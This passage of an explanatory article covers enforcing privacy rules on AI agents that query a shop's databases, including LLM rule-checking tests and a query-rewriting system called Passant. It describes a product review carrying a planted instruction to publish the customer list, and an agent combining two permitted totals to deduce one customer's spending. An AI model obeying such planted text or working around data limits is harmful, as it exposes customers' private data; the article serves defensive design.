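The test was harder than its rules suggest, because a model can't reliably work out an average over thousands of rows from 100 rows of results. In another of Summers's tests, GPT-5.2 had to judge 1,000 status changes, about 30% of which were forbidden. This time the prompt described the permitted changes, and the model made no mistakes, though it was about 100 times slower than a database check. This shows that models can enforce some rules well. A newer model would probably do better on the first test too, but it would still need a way to look at the missing data.

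### Putting the rule in the database

The Columbia researchers' alternative, data flow control, makes the database check how each result was derived. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, give the example of a US federal standard for public reports, which requires at least three people behind each figure. The shop could write that rule like this:

```
SOURCE orders
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT orders.customer_id) >= 3
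ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Suppose the agent asks for total sales by town. A program called Passant rewrites the query before it runs, in effect adding the last line here:

```sql
SELECT town, SUM(amount) FROM orders
GROUP BY town
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) >= 3;
```

The result omits any town with only one customer, so the agent never sees what that customer spent. This doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or a model's judgment.

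Recording every row behind every result can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Passant avoids this by calculating only what the rule needs. Summers measured almost no extra time on average across five database systems. A million rules that set a minimum group size need only one check, because the database can apply the strictest minimum. But if one customer insists on a group of at least 500, that minimum applies to everyone's data.

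Rules can also limit what reaches the agent. A customer's product review might contain an instruction to publish the customer list, and a branch copies that review along with everything else. Summers and colleagues suggest a rule that returns only rows marked as checked. The rule is safe but strict, since the agent can't read a new review until a person or program has checked it.

The method doesn't yet cover every kind of query, and it can't track data into a Python session or a file. The shop also has to put Passant in front of every branch, because if only the live database has it, an agent can run the unrestricted query on a copy.

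It is harder to stop an agent from combining two permitted answers to work out a forbidden one. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel expenses, then for the same total without one employee. At the shop, the agent could learn that a town's 12 customers spent $4,300 and that 11 of them spent $4,120. Both totals satisfy the rule, but the difference shows that the remaining customer spent $180. To prevent this, the shop would need to check each query against the agent's earlier ones, including those it ran on other branches.
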